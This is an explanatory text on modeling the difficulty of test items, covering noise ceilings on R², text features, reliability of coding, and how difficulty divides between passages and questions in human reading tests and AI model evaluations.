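Even a perfect theory of difficulty would not reach an R² of 1, because the difficulties it has to predict are themselves estimates. The highest R² it could expect is the share of variance in the estimates that is real:

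ceiling = variance of true difficulties / (variance of true difficulties + average squared standard error)

If 20 AI models take a test, the standard error of each item's estimated difficulty might be about 0.5. If the estimates have a variance of 1.25, about 0.25 of that is noise and 1.00 is real variation in difficulty. The ceiling on R² is then 1.00/1.25, or 0.80, so a feature model with a held-out R² of 0.60 explains 0.60/0.80, or 75%, of the real variation. The ceiling would rise to about 0.91 with 50 AI models taking the test, and to more than 0.99 with 1,000 test-takers.

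This can change which of two feature models looks better. An R² of 0.60 with 20 test-takers is slightly better than an R² of 0.70 with 1,000, because the second model explains only about 70% of the real variance.

The formula relies on standard errors that treat test-takers as independent. Twenty variants of one AI model provide much less information than 20 unrelated models, so the true ceiling may be lower. A more direct method is to split the test-takers into two halves, estimate the item difficulties separately in each, and correlate the two sets of estimates. If the correlation is r, the ceiling for the full group is 2r/(1 + r), so a correlation of 0.67 again gives 0.80. Keeping each family of models within one half prevents their shared quirks from inflating the correlation.

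### How well text predicts difficulty on human exams

In *Text-Based Approaches to Item Difficulty Modeling in Large-Scale Assessments*, Peters, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 articles on predicting the difficulty of exam items from their text. They counted each dataset or measure of difficulty separately, which made 46 studies, all with human test-takers. Thirteen results reported as R² ranged from 0.21 to 0.79 and averaged 0.48. Seventeen reported as correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.87 and averaged about 0.55.

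These averages don't agree well. Squaring the correlations gives an average of about 0.35, so the studies that reported R² seem to have done better than those that reported correlations. Both averages are probably too high, because Peters and colleagues used each study's best result on each measure, and nine studies didn't report how they divided items between training and testing. Noise is unlikely to explain the rest of the shortfall, because large exams typically try out their items on thousands of people.

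The results depend heavily on the subject of the items. The correlation of 0.87 came from a study of school mathematics and reading items, in which the language model GPT-4o rated features such as the skill required and the quality of the wrong options. The items ranged from kindergarten to fifth grade, and telling a fifth-grade item from a kindergarten one may be easier than ranking items within a grade.

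Medical exams are at the other extreme. Eleven of the 46 studies used the same 667 retired questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination, which the exam's makers released for a competition in 2024. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026) reports that the winning entry had a typical error of 0.299, compared with 0.311 for guessing the average difficulty for every question. That corresponds to a held-out R² of about 0.08.

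Another team in the competition fitted two linear regressions, one to a few hand-made features and the other to 768 numbers per question from BERT. Peters and colleagues report errors of 0.302 for the first and 0.614 for the second. The second error is about twice the error from guessing the average, which would put that regression's held-out R² near −2.9. The competition supplied only 466 training questions, so a regression on 768 numbers per question could fit them perfectly and still be useless for new ones.

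More data didn't help much. A 2019 study of 12,038 questions from the same exam reached a correlation of only 0.32, and no single feature had a correlation above about 0.11. Xiong and colleagues suspect that this is because the exam's writers must follow strict rules against padding, needlessly complicated wording and phrases that give away the answer. Those are the kinds of surface feature that a text-based model could use.

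Xiong and colleagues did better by asking language models which of two questions was harder, having them answer the questions, and combining these comparisons with the models' answers, their confidence, and simple item features. The predicted and actual orders of difficulty correlated at 0.45 on the same medical exam and at 0.49 on an exam for physician assistants. This could be useful to an exam board, but it does little to explain difficulty because it doesn't identify what made the models judge one question harder than another.

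### Reliable features

Explaining difficulty by items' features depends on coding those features accurately. If coders make random mistakes, the estimated weights shrink towards zero, so a feature can look unimportant just because it is hard to code. Suppose the number of facts is the only feature, its true variance is 1, and coding errors add 0.25 to that variance. A true weight of 0.6 per fact would then be estimated as about 0.6 × 1/1.25, or 0.48.

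Hwang, Kim and Lee (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Cognitive Complexity of Reading Comprehension Items?*, measured how well three experts agreed when coding two features of each item in a dataset called ReCo. Each item is a statement that a reader must judge true or not true from a passage. The first feature, evidence scope, is whether the reader needs one sentence of the passage, needs several, or finds too little information in it to judge the statement. The second, transformation level, is how far the statement departs from the passage's wording, from repeating the same words to requiring an inference. In the museum notice, one line would be enough to check that the museum opens at 10 on Saturdays. Checking that it stays open longer on Saturday than on Monday would take several lines and an inference.

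Three experts coded 898 statements. At least two of them gave the same label to 86% of the statements, but all three agreed on only 53%. Hwang and colleagues dropped the statements on which all three differed and settled the remaining disagreements themselves. They then had eight language models code the same features. The scores below are F1 scores, a measure of accuracy on which 100 is perfect, averaged so that rare categories count as much as common ones.

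| Feature | Best language model | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence scope | 74.8 | 87.0 |
| Transformation level, 3 categories | 82.0 | 84.9 |
| Transformation level, 5 categories | 61.3 | 83.0 |

The comparison favours the experts, because the final labels came largely from their votes. The language models are also about two years old, and newer ones may do better. However, the models tended to pick out fewer sentences of evidence than the experts did, and consistent coding errors like this can distort a weight even when several models are averaged.

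A more capable model is also not always a better coder. Hwang and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B coded both features less accurately with its reasoning mode on. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, GPT-5.4 was worse than the older GPT-4.1 at sorting reading and writing items by their difficulty for students, and tended to rate items as easier than they were.

Language models can also propose features of their own. In Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?*, Claude Opus 5 read several hundred medical questions together with their difficulties and wrote guides to what makes such questions hard. The guides listed features such as misleading cues and competing answer options, and gave little weight to length. But they didn't reliably help 12 language models rank new questions by difficulty. All five commercial models did worse with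 the guides on both exams, though the drop for Opus 5 was tiny. The models may already have taken these features into account, or the guides may be wrong, so the guides are still hypotheses.

The same experiment included a reliability check in which seven of the models judged which of two questions was harder, then judged the same pair in reverse order. Without the guides, they chose the same question both times in 63% to 85% of pairs, depending on the model and the exam, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. The models were judging overall difficulty, but researchers who use a language model to code features could run a similar check by changing the order of the categories in the prompt.

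### Changing a feature and measuring again

A perfectly coded feature can still mislead if it correlates with difficulty without causing it. Hwang and colleagues point out that an item requiring an inference from several sentences may be no harder than one that paraphrases a single sentence, if the second item has a more complex passage. A stronger test is to change the feature and see whether the item's difficulty changes.

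The classic human example is Susan Embretson's work on generated reasoning items, published in the 1990s. Each item was a grid of shapes with one cell missing, and people chose the shape that completed the pattern. Earlier research suggested that such items get harder when people must find and keep in mind more rules, and when the rules are more abstract. Embretson turned this theory into templates that fixed the number and kind of rules, then filled each template with different shapes to produce several items. If the theory is right, the rules should roughly predict how much difficulty differs between templates, and items from the same template should be about equally hard. Embretson found that the rules accounted for much of the variation in difficulty.

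A designer who generates items can also separate features that usually occur together, for example by making cluttered items with few rules and uncluttered items with many rules.

Researchers can also edit existing items, as Cui and colleagues did with school mathematics problems. Whatever else makes an item hard is then present in both versions and cancels out when one compares them. In the earlier example with two sets of ten different items, the standard error of the feature's weight couldn't fall below 0.36. If 50 AI models took ten items and an edited version of each, the standard error would be about 0.14, assuming the edit had the same effect on every item.

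Changing only one feature of an item is hard. In the question about how many hours longer the museum is open on Saturday than on Monday, adding the line about the Monday lunch closure means the test-taker needs another fact, but it also makes the notice longer. To separate these effects, a researcher could make another version that instead adds a line of the same length about the cloakroom. If only the lunch line makes the question harder, the extra length isn't the cause. But the lunch line also changes the correct answer from 3 to 4, which makes 3 a tempting wrong option. Testing both versions without answer options would show whether the extra fact makes the question harder by itself.

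## How can difficulty be divided between the input and the query?

A test that asks questions about long documents may be hard because the documents are long or because the questions are demanding. Once researchers have estimated each item's difficulty, they can divide the variation in difficulty into parts due to the inputs, the queries, and how the two are paired.

### Adding up the parts

The usual method is analysis of variance, which writes the difficulty of query q on input p as a sum:

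difficulty(p, q) = overall mean + input effect(p) + query effect(q) + interaction(p, q)

The overall mean is the average difficulty of all the items. The input effect is the average difficulty of the items on input p, across all queries, minus the overall mean. The query effect is the average difficulty of the items with query q, across all inputs, minus the overall mean. The interaction is the item's difficulty minus the sum of the other three terms, which is how much harder or easier this pairing is than expected from its input and query separately.

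Suppose a test has two kinds of query. A lookup asks for one stated fact, and an aggregation combines facts from all over the document. With a short and a long document, and invented difficulties, there are four items:

| | Lookup | Aggregation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short document | −1.0 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Long document | −0.5 | 2.0 | 0.75 |
| Average | −0.75 | 1.0 | 0.125 |

The overall mean is 0.125. The long document's average is 0.625 above it and the short document's is 0.625 below, so the input effects are ±0.625. The query effects, calculated the same way, are ±0.875. For aggregation on the long document, the mean, input effect and query effect add up to 0.125 + 0.625 + 0.875 = 1.625. The actual difficulty is 2.0, so the interaction is +0.375. The interaction is also +0.375 for lookup on the short document, and −0.375 for the other two items.

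Each effect has the same size in all four cells, so its variance is its square. The variances are 0.391 for the input, 0.766 for the query and 0.141 for the interaction. These add up to 1.297, the variance of the four difficulties. The input therefore accounts for about 30% of the variance, the query for 59% and the interaction for 11%.

Even an interaction of 11% can matter. The longer document adds 2.0 to the difficulty of aggregation but only 0.5 to that of lookup. The input effect is the average of these, 1.25, so someone who relied on it when lengthening documents to make a lookup test harder would get less than half the increase they expected.

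An interaction between the input and the query can reduce the input's share to zero even when the input affects difficulty. *Identifying Text-Task-Reader Interactions Related to Item and Block Difficulty* (Valencia, Wixson and colleagues, 2017) quotes an example from White's work on adult literacy, in which a text prints the year 1978 in italics. The italics help a reader whose question has the answer 1978 and distract one whose question has the answer 1979. Suppose both questions have difficulty 0 with plain type, and the italics change this to −0.5 for the first and +0.5 for the second. The two versions of the text then have the same average difficulty, so the input's share is zero, and the query and the interaction get 50% each.

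The size of an interaction also depends on the scale used to measure difficulty. In the document example, the longer document could add the same amount to both kinds of query on a scale that compressed high difficulties. Rasch difficulties and percentages correct are different scales, so they can give different shares for the same answers. No such rescaling would remove the interaction in White's example, because the italics make one question easier and the other harder.

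### Crossed and nested tests

The averages in the table require every kind of query to appear with every input, which statisticians call a crossed design. *Students Selecting Stories* (Campbell and Donahue, 1997) reports one from a US national reading assessment, with the same 11 comprehension questions for each of seven stories, or 77 pairs. According to Valencia and colleagues, no story was systematically harder, but performance on the same question varied significantly from story to story. In the sum, this means the input effects were close to zero but the interaction was not.

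Having several queries of each kind for each input is better still. With only one item per cell, the estimated interaction also includes the effects of quirks in wording and measurement error. If 20 documents each had the same five queries, and every difficulty estimate had a standard error of 0.5, the errors would add about 0.25 to the variance, and roughly three quarters of that would be counted as interaction. With two lookup queries on each document, the differences between them would show how large these wording effects and errors are.

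Most reading tests are nested instead, meaning each passage has its own questions. The old paper version of the SAT, a US college admissions test, had nine passages of 400 to 750 words with several questions each, according to *Do Changes in SAT Reading Passage Length Change Student Performance?* (Patterson, Ulrich and colleagues, 2026). Researchers can compare the variation between passages with the variation among the questions on one passage. But the variation within a passage mixes query effects with interactions, and a passage's average depends on which questions the test writers chose, so the most difficult passage could seem to be of average difficulty if its questions were easy.

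The digital SAT has 54 passages of 25 to 150 words, with one question each. In a test like this, an item of difficulty 1.5 could have a hard passage and an average question, or an average passage and a hard question. More test-takers would make the estimate of 1.5 more precise, but wouldn't help show how much of the difficulty comes from the passage and how much from the question.

### Features in place of crossing

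Even if no two items share an input, their features can still be crossed. Suppose a test has 200 documents with one query each, and it includes lookups and aggregations on both short and long documents. Coding long documents and aggregation queries as 1, and the alternatives as 0, researchers could fit this model:

difficulty = −1.0 + 0.5 × long + 1.0 × aggregation + 1.5 × long × aggregation

These weights reproduce the four difficulties in the table. The comparison that was impossible for a single document is possible for long documents as a group. But the model can only divide the part of the difficulty that its features capture. The effect of an obscure topic or a badly worded question ends up in the residual, and with one query per input, the data are not enough to tell whether a residual came from the input, the query or their pairing.

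It isn't always obvious which side a feature belongs to. Freedle and Kostin, in *Does the text matter in a multiple choice test of comprehension?*, sorted features by what a coder has to read. They studied 337 questions on 69 short recorded talks from TOEFL, an English test. A coder needs only the talk to code a text feature, and only the question and its options to code an item feature. Overlap features, such as how many words in an option also occur in the talk, require both. (Their item features include properties of the answer options, which really deserve a group of their own.)

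Freedle and Kostin count the type of question as an overlap feature, because a coder has to check the talk to see whether the answer is stated or has to be inferred. By the same rule, the number of facts in the museum example is an overlap feature. Answering "For how long is it open on Monday?" takes three facts only because the notice includes a lunch break. Without the lunch break, the same query would take two. Counting the number of facts as a query feature would therefore overstate the query's share of the difficulty.

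The number of inputs also limits how many input features a model can support. All the questions on a talk have the same text features, so for these features the sample is 69 talks, not 337 questions. Freedle and Kostin had 31 text features to choose from. If those had been random numbers, fitting all of them would still have explained about 31/68, or 46%, of the variance between talks.

### When hard inputs come with hard queries

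Test writers tend to ask demanding questions about rich material, so input and query features are often correlated. Suppose a test of 100 items has 40 lookups on short documents, 40 aggregations on long ones, and 10 items in each of the other two combinations, with the same four difficulties as before. Document length alone now explains 69.5% of the variance, and the kind of query alone explains 82.1%. A model that adds the two effects explains 95.3%.

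| Part of the variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Explained only by document length | 13% |
| Explained only by kind of query | 26% |
| Explained by either | 56% |
| Interaction | 5% |

The first row is what length adds to a model that already includes the kind of query (95.3 − 82.1), and the second is what the kind of query adds to a model that already includes length (95.3 − 69.5). The remaining 56% could be credited to either. Researchers will credit the input with about 70% of the variance if they enter its features first, and with 13% if they enter the query features first. Averaging the two orders gives 41%, but averaging is only a convention for splitting the shared part.

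The data still determine the effects, because all four combinations of document length and query type occur. A long document adds 0.5 to a lookup and 2.0 to an aggregation, as before. The 56% can't be assigned to either the document or the query because it comes from how the writers paired them. Writing more aggregations on short documents and more lookups on long ones would shrink it.

### Shares depend on the range of items

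If every document in the test were short, the input's share would be zero and the query's would be 100%, even though long documents would still be harder than short ones. A small input share can therefore mean either that inputs have little effect on difficulty or that the test's inputs are too similar to show an effect. The query's effect also depends on the input, since aggregation is 1.0 harder than lookup on the short document and 2.5 harder on the long one.

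For the same reason, one could learn little about 700-word passages from the digital SAT alone. Patterson and colleagues instead varied length deliberately, giving 367 students a shorter and a longer version of each of four passages, with two questions on each version, matched for skill and estimated difficulty. The students averaged 5.43 out of 8 on the shorter versions and 5.89 on the longer ones, and the researchers concluded that length had no meaningful effect on performance.

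Comparing shorter and longer versions of a passage is a much better way to study length than comparing shares of variance, but two questions per version is very few. On the history and social studies passage, students averaged 1.08 out of 2 with the shorter version and 1.53 with the longer. That gap could easily come from the particular questions, and recruiting more students wouldn't show whether it did. If the difficulty estimates used for matching already accounted for passage length, the matching would also have hidden some of the effect of length.

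Reporting an effect in units of difficulty, with the range of inputs it covers, is more useful to other researchers than reporting the percentage of variance it explains. They can check on another test whether going from 100 to 700 words adds 0.5 to difficulty, but the finding that length explains 30% of the variance may be true only of the original test.

### Multiplying the parts instead

Adding the parts implies that an easy query can make up for a hard input. Kim, Bolt and Wollack (2021), in *Noncompensatory MIRT For Passage-Based Tests*, propose a model in which it can't. Their passage-based noncompensatory model is a relative of the multicomponent models that Embretson and Yang describe, and multiplies two Rasch formulas:

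P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(passage ability − passage-related difficulty))) × 1 / (1 + exp(−(general ability − passage-independent difficulty)))

To identify the main idea of a passage, for example, a reader has to understand the passage well enough and know what a main idea is. Each item has two difficulties, one for each requirement. Passage ability is the reader's general ability plus a shift for that passage, which might reflect how familiar its topic is. The passage-related difficulty is different from the input effect because it can differ between two questions on the same passage that draw on different information.

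Suppose a main-idea question has a passage-related difficulty of 1 and a passage-independent difficulty of −2, and a vocabulary question has these values swapped. A reader with both abilities at 0 has a 0.27 × 0.88 = 0.24 chance of answering either question correctly. If an editor makes the passage clearer, lowering both passage-related difficulties by 1, the chance rises to 0.44 for the main-idea question but only to 0.26 for the vocabulary question. The model produces this difference without a separate interaction term.

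In *Psychometric Modeling Approaches for Understanding Item Response Process*, Kim (2022) fitted the model to 2,500 students' answers to 36 questions on eight passages. Passage-related difficulty was generally high relative to passage-independent difficulty for main-idea and inference questions, and low for vocabulary questions. We would expect this pattern if the two numbers measure what their names suggest.

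This model also scored better than an additive one on a measure of fit that penalizes complexity, but that is weak evidence that the parts multiply. The real test had only four or five questions per passage, and in Kim's simulations with four per passage, the multiplicative model scored better even when the additive model had generated the answers.

The model also needs a lot of data. The estimated gap between an item's two difficulties correlated at 0.66 with the true gap when there were 1,000 simulated test-takers and four questions per passage, and at 0.97 when there were 2,500 test-takers and six questions per passage. The model separates the two difficulties using the unusually good or bad results that some test-takers get on particular passages. If AI models differed little in this way, even a large sample wouldn't help. An evaluator with 50 AI models would do better to measure one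 of the difficulties directly, for instance by giving the models only the lines of the museum notice that a question requires.

### Removing the input

A simpler experiment is to ask the query without its input and see whether test-takers can still answer it. Researchers do the same with multimodal tests by hiding the image or the text. *Answering Reading Comprehension Items without Passages on the SAT* (Katz, Lautenschlager and colleagues, 1990) found that college students scored well above chance on SAT reading questions without seeing the passages. Questions that were harder without the passage also tended to be harder with it.

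Success without the input shows that something else is enough to answer the item, such as prior knowledge or clues in the options. Powers and Wilson (1993), in *Passage Dependence of the New SAT Reading Comprehension Questions*, asked able students how they answered questions without the passage. Most often, they chose answers consistent with the other questions, or worked out the theme of the missing passage from the whole set. Freedle and Kostin (1996), in *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test*, found that students guessed a larger share of the questions correctly when a passage had more of them. An evaluator should put each query to an AI model in a separate session to keep out clues from the other queries.

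The answer options can also reveal the answer. *EpiQAL* (2026), which tests language models on epidemiology questions about documents, reports that Mistral Large got 90% of the answers in one part exactly right with the document and 4% without it. In another part, where the options carried some information, its score fell less, from 64% to 35%. Removing the input therefore leaves both the query and the answer-side features.

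The removal test measures whether an item depends on its input, not how much difficulty the input adds. Nobody can answer "When does the museum open on Saturday?" without the notice, but with the notice it is the easiest of the museum queries.

This helps explain an old dispute about the SAT. Freedle and Kostin answered Katz and colleagues with a regression in which passage features explained much more of the variance in difficulty than question features. They concluded that their opponents had exaggerated the role of other factors, a charge that *The SAT Reading Task in Question* disputes. Both findings could be right, because students may be able to guess many answers without a passage, while the passages still explain why some questions are harder than others when students can read them. The regression also had 46 passage features and only 19 question features, so the passage features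 could fit more noise.

Success without the input also does not show that a model ignores the input when it has it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, used pairs of sentences in which the task is to say whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A language model trained on only the second sentences was right 70% of the time, compared with 91% for one trained on both. The researchers then took items that simpler models had got right, from this dataset and a related one, and edited the context so that the correct answer changed. A model that ignored the context would have kept its old answers and been wrong. The models trained on full items got 75% to 90% right on seven of the eight kinds of edit, and 42% on the other.

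A dataset can also pass the removal test and still contain a shortcut. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) put a code word in each sentence of such pairs, chosen so that the two words revealed the answer only together. A model given both sentences could then get every answer right without understanding either, but the code was useless to a model given only one. They found a milder shortcut of this kind in the real data. Adding the last noun of the first sentence to the second raised a model's accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%, although that noun would seem useless to a person.

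## What have reading tests for people shown about input and query?

Reading researchers have tried since the 1980s to separate the difficulty of a passage from the difficulty of the questions about it, and their results seem to conflict. In some studies of human test-takers, features of the passage predicted difficulty and features of the question hardly mattered, while other such studies found the reverse.

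### Understanding the passage and choosing an answer

*Component latent trait models for paragraph comprehension tests* (Embretson and Wetzel, 1987) divides answering a multiple-choice reading question into two stages. In the first, text representation, the reader builds an understanding of the passage. In the second, response decision, the reader uses that understanding to choose an option.

Researchers used the LLTM to compare several lists of features. One list described the passage's propositions, which are single statements such as "the museum shuts for lunch on Mondays". Another included counts of surface features and a measure of how common the words were, and a third included the level of each question. The lists that succeeded in predicting difficulty covered both stages broadly.

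Embretson and Wetzel also found that the two stages draw on different abilities. This makes it difficult to assign each item a single difficulty, since readers with different strengths will find different items hard. It also means that making a test harder by writing trickier options changes what the test measures.

Nearly 20 years later, *Item Difficulty Modeling of Paragraph Comprehension Items* (Gorin and Embretson, 2006) applied the same division to the GRE, a US exam for applicants to graduate school. This time, only the decision features contributed significantly to difficulty. GRE passages are all written for university graduates, so they may differ too little for their text features to matter much.

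### Features that need both the passage and the question

Freedle and Kostin came to nearly the opposite conclusion about the TOEFL English test. *The Prediction of TOEFL Reading Comprehension Item Difficulty for Expository Prose Passages* (Freedle and Kostin, 1993) reports that eight features, all of them text or overlap features, explained 33% of the variance in the difficulty of 213 reading questions. In their later study of TOEFL's recorded talks, they again explained at least 33% of the variance, and features of the questions alone accounted for very little of it.

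They wanted to answer critics who had shown that students can get many SAT reading questions right without the passage. They argued that if features of the passage predict difficulty, test-takers must be paying attention to the passage. They required the text to have at least some effect, and considered the evidence stronger if the text mattered more than the question. *The SAT Reading Task in Question*, their reply about the SAT, reports that passage features sometimes explained more than half of the variance in difficulty.

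The critics had also found that the same questions tended to be hard with and without the passage. Freedle and Kostin replied in 1996 that this correlation grows with the number of related questions, because students look for a coherent theme whether they have the passage or only the questions. That weakens the critics' inference, but it doesn't show that looking for a theme also explains the remaining correlation.

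It makes sense for this argument to count overlap features as features of the passage, because the position of the answer in a talk can't affect someone who isn't listening. But asking a different question about the same talk also changes where the answer is, so this doesn't show that the input, rather than the query, makes an item hard.

Embretson separates input from query differently than Freedle and Kostin do. Schneider and colleagues report that in Embretson and Wetzel's study, difficulty was associated with comparing information in the passage with the options. Embretson's two-stage model treats that comparison as part of deciding on a response. Freedle and Kostin's scheme treats it as an overlap feature, which counts as evidence that the passage matters. The same finding could therefore support either side, so some of the disagreement is only about labels, but not all of it, since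 features of the passage alone were also among the eight that predicted TOEFL difficulty.

Like the SAT regression, the study of talks had uneven numbers of features, with 11 question features and 70 text and overlap features. Seven of the 11 question features correlated significantly with difficulty, as did 36 of the 70 others, so question features were at least as likely as the others to be related to difficulty.

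Items were harder when test-takers had to listen to more of the talk before reaching the relevant part, and generally easier when the relevant information came early. The overall length of the talk and the average length of its sentences had no significant effect. Unexpectedly, talks with more long words had easier questions, and Freedle and Kostin had no clear explanation. Testing 81 features at the usual 5% level would produce about four significant correlations by chance alone, so a single unexpected result like this deserves little weight.

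### Harder passages and older readers

The strongest evidence that difficulty depends on the passage comes from a test with an unusually wide range of readers. In *What Makes Reading Difficult?*, Toyama analyzed 10,547 readers' answers to questions on 48 passages, which ranged from first-grade level to beyond the end of high school. After allowing for the readers' vocabulary, features of the text explained over half of the variance in difficulty, and features of the questions did not. Sentence length and word frequency were among the text features that also held up in cross-validation.

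Studies that compare items within a school grade have explained much less of the variation in difficulty. Schneider and colleagues cite 2015 work by Ferrara and Steedle in which text complexity explained only 1% of it within grades 3 to 8.

Both results could be right even if complexity has the same effect in both tests. Suppose each grade level of complexity adds 0.3 to an item's difficulty, and everything else about the items contributes a standard deviation of 1. If a test's passages are spread evenly over 12 grade levels, complexity will account for about 52% of the variance in difficulty. If all the passages are meant for one grade, and their complexity has a standard deviation of one grade level, it will account for about 8%. The passages in Schneider and colleagues' data have roughly that standard deviation within a grade on the Flesch-Kincaid scale, which is based on sentence and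 word length.

The measure of difficulty also matters. Test writers give harder passages to older students, who read better, so the share of students who answer correctly may stay about the same from grade to grade. Using that share as the measure of difficulty removes most of the effect of harder passages. To measure that effect, researchers need a vertical scale, which puts items for different grades on one scale of difficulty.

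Schneider and colleagues had such a scale for their state reading test, whose 1,493 items covered 180 passages and grades 3 to 8. They fitted two linear regressions. Both included the question's topic and format, whether the passage was literary or informational, and two expert ratings of the question's demands. The first also included the grade. The second replaced the grade with the passage's length, Flesch-Kincaid score and Lexile score, which is based on sentence length and word frequency.

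The regression with grade had a held-out R² of 0.34, and the regression with the measures of the text had one of 0.37. Lexile scores correlated at 0.90 with grade, so the two regressions used much of the same information. Schneider and colleagues conclude that such scores largely stand in for grade level.

They also describe the text measures as adding 3% beyond grade, but neither regression included both grade and the text measures, so the difference between the regressions doesn't measure what text adds to grade. Their published correlations give a better idea. Holding grade constant reduces the correlation with difficulty from 0.30 to about 0.18 for Lexile, and from 0.33 to about 0.25 for passage length. Longer passages seem to go with harder questions within a grade, though that could be because they give writers more room to ask demanding ones.

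The 10 random splits in this study divided items rather than passages. This probably didn't inflate the results much, because a weighted sum with three passage measures can't fit 180 passages individually. But the study doesn't show how well the regression would predict the difficulty of items on new passages.

Grade can also enter the difficulty scores themselves. Kapoor, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Item Difficulty for Reading Comprehension Items*, used 1,076 items on 170 passages from tests in New York and Texas, also for grades 3 to 8. They had only the share of students who answered each item correctly, which averaged around 60% in every grade. To put the items on one scale, they took the average ability of each grade from a different test and assumed the Rasch model:

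difficulty = average ability of the grade − log(share correct / share incorrect)

On this scale, an item that 60% of third-graders get right has a difficulty of −0.30, while one that 60% of eighth-graders get right has a difficulty of 1.69. The whole gap of about 2 units comes from the abilities assigned to the two grades.

Kapoor and colleagues predicted difficulty from the state, grade and year, without using the passage or the question, and got a correlation of 0.72 on held-out items. Linguistic features of the text reached 0.75 without the grade, and combining everything they had coded reached only 0.76. The combination should have done better if the text features contained much information besides the grade. The typical error fell from 0.64 with only the state, grade and year to 0.59 with all the coded features, a reduction of about 15% in squared error.

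A correlation of 0.76 across grades is therefore compatible with weak predictions within a grade. Grade alone accounts for about 6% of the variance in difficulty in Schneider and colleagues' data and about half in Kapoor and colleagues', although both datasets come from state reading tests for the same grades. Differences between the tests may contribute to this gap, but the methods used to put the grades on a common scale probably explain most of it.

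### Where the evidence is and how much is needed

The features that have predicted difficulty most consistently describe how the question relates to the passage. They include where the evidence is, how much of it the reader needs, how closely the question's wording matches it, and what else in the passage looks like an answer. In the museum notice, the line that gives Monday's hours as 12 to 5 seems to be enough to work out how long the museum is open that day, but the reader also needs the line about lunch.

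The most detailed work on input and query concerns adult literacy. *Understanding Document Literacy* (Kirsch and Mosenthal, 1988) studied 61 tasks that a national sample of young US adults had done with documents such as forms, tables and graphs. *Interpreting the Adult Literacy Scales and Literacy Levels* (Kirsch, Jungeblut and Mosenthal) describes cutting a list of 13 features to five, which explained 89% of the variance in the share of people who succeeded at each task.

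One of the five was the amount of information in the document, which is a feature of the input. The other four all required the coder to look at both the document and the task:

- the number of labels or headings that the task required the reader to use
- the number of separate entries that the reader had to process
- how directly the wording of the task corresponded to the wording of the document
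- how the reader obtained the answer, from simply locating it to combining information from different parts of the document

The figure of 89% is too high because it comes from the same tasks used to choose the features. But overfitting can't account for most of the 89%, since five random features would explain only about 8% of the variance among 61 tasks, and all 13 would explain about 22%. Mosenthal (1996) later explained 80% of the variance among 217 document tasks from five national surveys in *Understanding the strategies of document literacy and their conditions of use*. The predictors were the type of strategy the task required and four other features, three of them very similar to the ones above.

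These results are much better than the 33% for TOEFL. The tasks varied widely, from signing one's name on a picture of a Social Security card to searching complicated tables. The entries in a table are also easier to count reliably than the ideas in an essay. The same five features predicted less well among people with no more than eight years of schooling, explaining 56%.

Kirsch and colleagues then adapted the features to prose. Type of match describes what the reader must do to connect the question with the text. A question scores 1 if the reader must find one piece of information, 2 if they must repeat the search to find more, 3 if they must compare pieces of information, 4 if they must contrast them, and 5 if they must draw on outside knowledge. Coders add points if the question has extra clauses, asks for several answers or requires an inference.

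Plausibility of distractors, scored from 1 to 5, measures how well other information in the passage fits the question and how close that information is to the answer. "Distractors" here means this other information, not wrong answer options. Type of information, also scored from 1 to 5, measures how abstract the answer is.

The seven tasks below are based on three articles, all at an eighth-grade level according to a readability formula. A task's difficulty, on a scale from 0 to 500, is the score at which a person has an 80% chance of success.

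| Article | Task | Type of match | Distractors | Type of information | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marathon swimmer | Underline the sentence about what she ate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 208 |
| Marathon swimmer | Give the age at which she began competing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 250 |
| Physical punishment | Name one alternative to it | 2 | 2 | 3 | 251 |
| Physical punishment | List two reasons why people still accept it | 3 | 2 | 4 | 285 |
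| Physical punishment | List two reasons against it | 3 | 3 | 4 | 312 |
| Charge-card receipts | List two similarities between the old and new systems | 4 | 2 | 4 | 346 |
| Charge-card receipts | List two differences between them | 7 | 5 | 5 | 441 |

The second task scores 4 for distractors because the swimmer's current age, 23, comes earlier in the article than 15, the age at which she began competing. In the article on punishment, the words "I think there are two reasons for this" introduce the reasons why people accept it, but the reasons against it are scattered through the text. For the article about receipts, asking about differences instead of similarities raises the difficulty by 95 points, nearly two standard deviations of young adults' scores in 1985.

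In the scores that Kirsch and colleagues list for 44 prose tasks, difficulty has a correlation of about 0.81 with type of match, about 0.72 with plausibility of distractors, and only about 0.31 with readability. The comparison puts readability at a slight disadvantage, because 40 of the 44 tasks used texts between sixth- and tenth-grade level.

More seriously, the researchers revised the scoring rules over several years while they could see which tasks people found hard. The task about similarities gets 3 points for a comparison and 1 for asking for two answers. By the same rules, the task about differences would get 5 of its 7 points. The other 2 must come from the rules about clauses and inferences, which leave more to the coder's judgement. A coder who knew that a task was very hard might be more likely to award those points. However, Kirsch and Mosenthal also used what they had learned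 from the document tasks to design new tasks at intended levels of difficulty, which is a better test of the rules than fitting them to existing tasks.

### Similar features in school tests

Valencia and colleagues looked for features of this kind in the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests US students in grades 4, 8 and 12. They analyzed 104 items in 13 blocks, each with one passage and its questions. The blocks used only eight different passages, because five of the blocks had been given in two grades.

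Neither of two readability scores was significantly correlated with the average difficulty of a block's items, although the scores were correlated with each other. About 27% of the variance in the share of correct answers was between blocks, and the other 73% was among questions on the same passage.

The researchers also scored each item on 11 characteristics. Seven of these tended to rise and fall together, including how much text the reader needed, how much the reader had to combine information, and how closely the wording of the question and answer matched the passage. Items that scored one standard deviation higher on the average of these seven had a share of correct answers about 6 percentage points lower. The largest single effect, 8 points, was for the number of pieces of information a full answer required.

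Features of the blocks, such as grade and readability, explained 18% of the variance by themselves. Features of the items explained 25%, and the two sets together explained 59%. The combined figure exceeds the sum of the other two probably because some of the more demanding items went to older students, whose greater ability hid part of the effect of those demands.

Valencia and colleagues warn that these percentages are likely to be overestimates. Their scoring guide is another reason for caution, because they developed it by working backwards from the students' results on the same items, so it was bound to fit those results to some extent. When they analyzed each grade separately, no characteristic was significantly related to difficulty in all three grades. The need to pull information together was significant in grades 4 and 12, and the amount of text needed was significant only in grade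 4.

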